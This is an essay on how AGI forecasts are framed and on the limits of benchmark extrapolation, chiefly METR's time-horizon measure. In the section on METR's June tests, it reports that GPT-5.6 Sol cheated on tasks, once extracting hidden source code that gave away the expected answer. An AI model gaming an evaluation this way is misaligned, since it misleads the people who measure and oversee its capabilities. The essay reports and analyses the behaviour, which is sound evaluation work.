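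AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of one year. It pools the two questions and reports a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling alone can't produce the 20% figure. If half of the pool gives a 50% chance by 2047, the average for the pool must be at least 25% by then. The 20% must also reflect a different way of combining individual answers, and that choice affects the date too.

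### Letting experts vote

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI experts and of forecasters with good track records, known as superforecasters, has a different way of recognising the event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
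- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. In spring 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

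An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 62.5% around 2057, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes their forecast sound about seven years earlier than it is.

The panel's event should also be easier to achieve than AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, because it leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail 10% of tasks and lets it cost more than a person. Yet the experts' date for it is later than 2042. The delay before a product goes on sale and a majority accepts it may account for a few years of the gap. The rest probably reflects who answered and how the questions were framed. This supports Sarma and colleagues' view that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement, and that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

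A vote always produces an answer, but panelists then have to predict one another's opinions. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, critics objected to how the Institute had reported an earlier question about scenarios for 2030. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, but the Institute had reported this as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress. These can be very different claims. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The Institute corrected the wording.

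If no validated test exists by then, the voters will have to rely on benchmarks, work samples and their own experience with AI products. Researchers in the Cybernews survey had the same kinds of evidence and were divided. The main text of the Institute's post sets the threshold for its event at the 90th percentile, but a footnote refers to beating "top human performance".

### A narrower event

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids some of these problems by forecasting an "automated coder", an AI system that could replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. The company could check this fairly directly by seeing whether its projects still need people to write code, but outsiders would have to trust its account. The event covers only one occupation, so a system could qualify while being poor at law or conversation. The group chose it because automated programming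 might speed up AI research, so the event is a useful warning even if the system isn't AGI in either the cognitive or the economic sense.

The blog post *My AI Opinions* forecasts a broader event, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It gives a 25% chance of this by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Forecast | Event | Physical skills? | Latest 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system meets four criteria | No | September 2027 |
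| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system meets four harder criteria | Yes, a model car | November 2030 |
| *My AI Opinions* | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
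| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | 2098 |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they are for different events. Both forecasts could be right if a system met Metaculus's weaker criteria in 2027 but AI still needed decades to become able to do every job.

### Does the missing test discredit the dates?

Some sceptics take the lack of a test as a reason to distrust forecasts of AGI altogether. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

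1. A justified forecast needs a measurable event.
2. No validated measure of general intelligence exists.
3. Therefore, dates for AGI are unjustified.

A critic of near-term forecasts uses IQ tests to support the second premise. GPT-4 scored above 100 on some of them, but hardly anyone concluded that it was a general intelligence. The critic sees no better reason to treat other benchmark scores as measures of how far a system is from general intelligence. This is a good objection to inferring a date from scores alone, but it doesn't show that the event can't be forecast.

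The first premise is true if it means that people must eventually be able to agree on whether the event happened, since otherwise nobody can score the forecast. But the event doesn't need a validated psychological measure. Economists forecast recessions in the United States, where a committee decides whether one has occurred by looking at several kinds of data. The committee can be slow, and announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, but forecasts of recessions are still meaningful. However, economists can check their methods against many past recessions, while Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasters have no resolved forecasts of AGI to learn from.

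The second premise holds for AGI in the cognitive sense. For AGI in the economic sense, a forecaster can define the event by AI's effect on work, without any cognitive test. For example, the event might be AI doing half of all knowledge-work jobs, which would show up in payrolls and in firms' spending on AI. Such figures need interpretation, since employment also falls in recessions, but a change this large would be hard to miss.

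Economic outcomes are a late sign of AI capability. *My AI Opinions* calls the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them the "diffusion gap". The post gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. It cites regulation and the work of training AI for each use as reasons for the delay, and compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs. If capable AI arrived in 2034 and the gap lasted ten years, people who waited for the employment figures would not learn of it until 2044. The critic of near-term forecasts also considers economic performance too harsh a test to register early progress, though a sounder one than benchmarks.

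A validated battery would be most useful during that gap, because it could show that AI was able to do most knowledge work before firms had reorganised around it. Without one, the defender's case for 2034 depends partly on impressions. The post argues that AI is already smart enough in one sense, because it answers quantum physics problems that take a higher IQ than most knowledge work does. People do need a higher IQ to answer them, but human norms don't show what else a machine can do. The post then relies on a trend in the length of tasks that AI completes, and on a subjective feeling that qualities such as situational awareness are improving about as fast. The author openly presents this as a judgement, and the wide spread from 2027 to 2045 suits such evidence better than a single year would.

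The lack of a validated test doesn't support late dates either. The same critic put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, using a definition that requires a machine to learn from as few examples as a person and to be at least as reliable. No validated battery measures those qualities across human abilities, so by the first premise this forecast would be unjustified too. It is also far more confident than one with a median of 2034. If nobody can measure how far AI is from general intelligence, it could be further away or closer than the scores suggest. The critic's other reasons for doubt, such as a possible shortage of training data and disappointing returns for firms that use AI, could justify a later date.

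Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. They advise governments to revise their assumptions when narrower events occur, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first event would be fairly easy to recognise, but the second would require someone to decide what counts as half of AI research. The companies that hold most of the evidence have an interest in the answer.

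## Forecasting from scores that lack a validated scale

Forecasters often estimate when general AI will arrive by extending a trend in test scores. This works only if equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability and the end point corresponds to general AI.

Suppose a benchmark score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 95%. A straight line through the two scores rises 30 percentage points a year and reaches 95% after another 1.5 years. A logistic curve, which flattens as it nears 100%, takes about 2.1 years. This curve rises at a constant rate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The log-odds are −1.39 at 20%, 0 at 50% and 2.94 at 95%, so the score gained 1.39 in the first year and must gain another 2.94.

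Waiting for more data may not settle which curve is right. Both predict a score of 80% a year from now, so a third annual score could fit them equally well. But one reaches 99% in 1.6 years and the other in 3.3. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that always answers correctly will score only about 90%, and both dates will be wrong.

The forecaster also has to know what a score of 95% shows about a system's abilities. A system that answers 95% of accounting questions correctly may still be unable to do an accountant's job, so predicting when a system will reach that score is not the same as predicting when it will be able to do the job.

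### Timing tasks on people

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single one to provide a long-term trend. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tried to solve this by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a human takes to complete it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Most of the paper's 170 tasks are in software. One task, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

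METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no such times. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

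For each AI system, METR fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task length)))

The time-horizon method uses the item response model, with the logarithm of the time humans take on a task in place of the task's difficulty. An AI system's horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, not how long the system works by itself. Agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average over tasks on which the system's reliability varies widely. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

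### Competing doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend. The last column of this table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours (a working month), an increase of 3.4 doublings.

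| Trend since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | From 16 to 167 hours, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 665 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 443 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 300 days |

If a system had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, the fastest trend would put the horizon at one working month in March 2027, and the slowest would do so in March 2028. The longest series includes models such as GPT-2 that have little in common with current ones, while the shortest fits recent progress better but is based on few models.

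The new tasks also changed the trend. Although the models were the same, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made growth since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the forecast date depends partly on which tasks METR happened to include.

### Half the time or four times in five

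Few employers would delegate work to a system that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, read from the same curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at both levels. If that continues, the choice of level delays the forecast by 3.4 doublings:

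| Success rate | Horizon in February 2026 | 167 hours, doubling every 89 days | 167 hours, doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% | 70 minutes | November 2027 | December 2029 |

Bookkeeping may need a 99% success rate. The fitted curve would put Opus 4.6's horizon at that rate at about 19 seconds, but this estimate can't be trusted. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. The current set has 228 tasks across all lengths.

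### Near the top of the scale

METR can measure a system's time horizon well only if the system fails some of the tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. That range spans 3.5 doublings, or between ten months and nearly two years of progress, depending on the trend used. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

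The human completion times are also least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one task for which METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when a system does strictly better. However, METR found that the estimates from reasonable alternative curves mostly stay within the published margins of error.

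In May 2026 METR added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
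|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right as a measure of ability. Copying the answer doesn't show whether a system can do the task. Leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The highest value is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which corresponds to 13 months of progress on the fastest trend and two and a half years on the slowest.

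METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond other leading systems, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but the judgement can't then be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

METR has since extended its tests. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's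 staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks allow the scale to measure higher levels of ability, but they can't show whether the same scale also measures judgement.

### What the horizon measures

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so it doesn't directly measure endurance, the ability to keep working towards a goal. A task can take people a long time because it has many steps, because they have to learn something first, or because they type slowly, and these may be very different problems for a machine. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to rating their difficulty by human time.

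Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks. Their model allowed a nonlinear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty for AI systems than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

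Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor therefore doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Some of the growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, may have been easy progress across the flat part of the scale. But that probably doesn't explain all the recent speed. The horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, which is a doubling roughly every 100 days, and both models are beyond the flat part. Nobody knows whether the scale changes slope again at 100 hours.

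The horizon also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors and regular maintainers fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, work that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take someone familiar with the software between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR therefore compares its results with what a new hire could do, not an experienced employee.

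Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed only about three people per task, recruited them mainly through its staff's contacts, and paid them by the hour. These are fair criticisms of the human baseline, though METR also paid bonuses for speed. They weaken the trend less, because if everyone had taken twice as long as a typical programmer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged.

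*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift a forecast by about 3.5 months at the fastest doubling time and eight months at the slowest. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

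Witkin also suspects contamination, since he estimates that about a third of the tasks in METR's main set have public solutions. In its March analysis, METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, and most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks. Contamination probably doesn't explain the overall trend, but a handful of tasks can greatly change the estimate for the newest model.

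### Outside software

In follow-up work, METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to use a computer by looking at the screen. If they grew at the same rate as software horizons, they would trail them by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is 1.3 to 1.6 years on the fastest trend and 2.9 to 3.6 years on the slowest. A forecast of when AI can do office work therefore depends on how much of that work resembles programming. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

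Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, a program can grade them, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as whether the environment changes during the task. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. Kwa and colleagues reply in effect that success rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. That supports their estimated rate of improvement more than their estimated level of ability, and the comparison covers only models from early 2025 or before.

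A better check comes from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks for its staff without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls with task length as METR's curve assumes, these four figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The March value is about a seventh of the 5.9 hours that METR's tests gave GPT-5.2, a model released three months earlier. But the implied doubling time is about five months, between METR's shortest and longest estimates. This rough evidence suggests that METR's tasks greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle at OpenAI, though they may give roughly the right rate of improvement.

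In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a harsher conclusion from data on work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the gap between the measured and predicted horizons is widening. Four months is a short period for measuring growth, and 80% horizons are sensitive to the choice of fitted curve. His evidence that the horizon is lower than predicted is stronger than his evidence that the gap is widening. Performance also varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

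### From a working month to AGI

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours as a target partly because new employees begin to be useful after about a month of work. Their central estimate in 2025 was that AI systems would reach this target in mid-2029. They specified that this forecast was for software tasks, not AGI.

No particular horizon corresponds to AGI. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a manager, so even a horizon of three years wouldn't show whether a system could do a three-year job with normal supervision or with none. One argument holds that AGI would have an unlimited horizon, because it could work on a project for as long as people can. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches an unlimited horizon, so each doubling would eventually have to take less time than the one before.

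If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the forecast date is extremely sensitive to how much less. Suppose the next doubling takes 89 days. If each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in 890 days, or about two and a half years. At 5% it takes nearly five years, and at 0% it never happens. Measurements of past horizons are too imprecise to distinguish between these rates. According to METR's January post, changing the setting for this speed-up in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

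### Extending the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software because it combines many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian note that it is harder to interpret than METR's measure because it isn't expressed in human units. A forecaster can predict when a model will reach 170, as far above GPT-5 (150) as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130), but no value of the index corresponds to AGI or to doing most office work.

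Some forecasters fill this gap by converting index values into METR time horizons and extrapolating from those. This is useful for models that METR hasn't tested, but the forecasts are subject to every doubt about the horizons, and the relationship between the two measures may not hold for later models.

A steady slope on the index is good evidence that progress on benchmarks hasn't stalled, but it doesn't show that ability grows by equal amounts. Suppose Epoch replaced every capability value c with e^(c/10) and adjusted its formula for expected scores to match. A steady rise of 10 points a year would become growth by a factor of 2.7 each year. Both scales would fit the benchmark results equally well, so the scores alone can't show which one measures ability in equal steps.

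This problem affects claims that progress is speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate draws on the slope of the Epoch index. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, since with public models alone one could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

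A sudden bend in the line would still appear after a smooth change of scale, because the change would multiply the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor. A gradual acceleration might disappear, since another scale could turn the curve into a straight line. It is hard to tell a bend from a gradual acceleration using a year of scattered points, so the figure of two depends partly on Epoch's scale. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, also notes that the finding applies to tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for this from the public report.

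### Can an unvalidated measure still forecast well?

Defenders of extrapolation can reply that a measure doesn't have to be valid to predict. For example, someone could use children's shoe sizes to forecast next year's vocabulary scores because both increase with age, but this would stop working once the children's feet stopped growing and their vocabulary didn't. An unvalidated AI score may also forecast an outcome well as long as the relationship between them holds, but a forecaster who doesn't know what causes that relationship can't tell when it will end.

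Forecasts of the scores themselves have been fairly accurate, and the errors have mostly been underestimates. In the nine months after METR's first paper, horizons grew about sixfold. The earlier trend of doubling every 207 days predicted growth by a factor of 2.5, while a doubling time of 109 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 on the same tasks, gives a factor of 5.7. The accuracy of the extrapolation therefore depended on which past period it used.

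Experts made the same kind of error. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast a longest horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and ARC Prize had also underestimated how well AI would do at its games.

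Cotra's forecast also shows how a poor scale can make a prediction impossible to score. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 11.3 hours, far below her median, if METR counts the model's cheating as failure, but more than eleven times her median if it counts the cheating as success.

Scores have been worse at predicting useful work, and here they have mostly led to overestimates. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark, but according to Second Thoughts they were still useless for most tasks. GPT-5.5's very different scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would have led to opposite forecasts about remote work.

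METR has also tried measuring progress in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. A forecaster with only these two models' results would have had only a flat line at zero to extend, even though METR's time horizon was already rising quickly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 later achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

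AI systems can also be economically valuable despite low success rates. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In October, those agents still failed on about two-thirds of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours.
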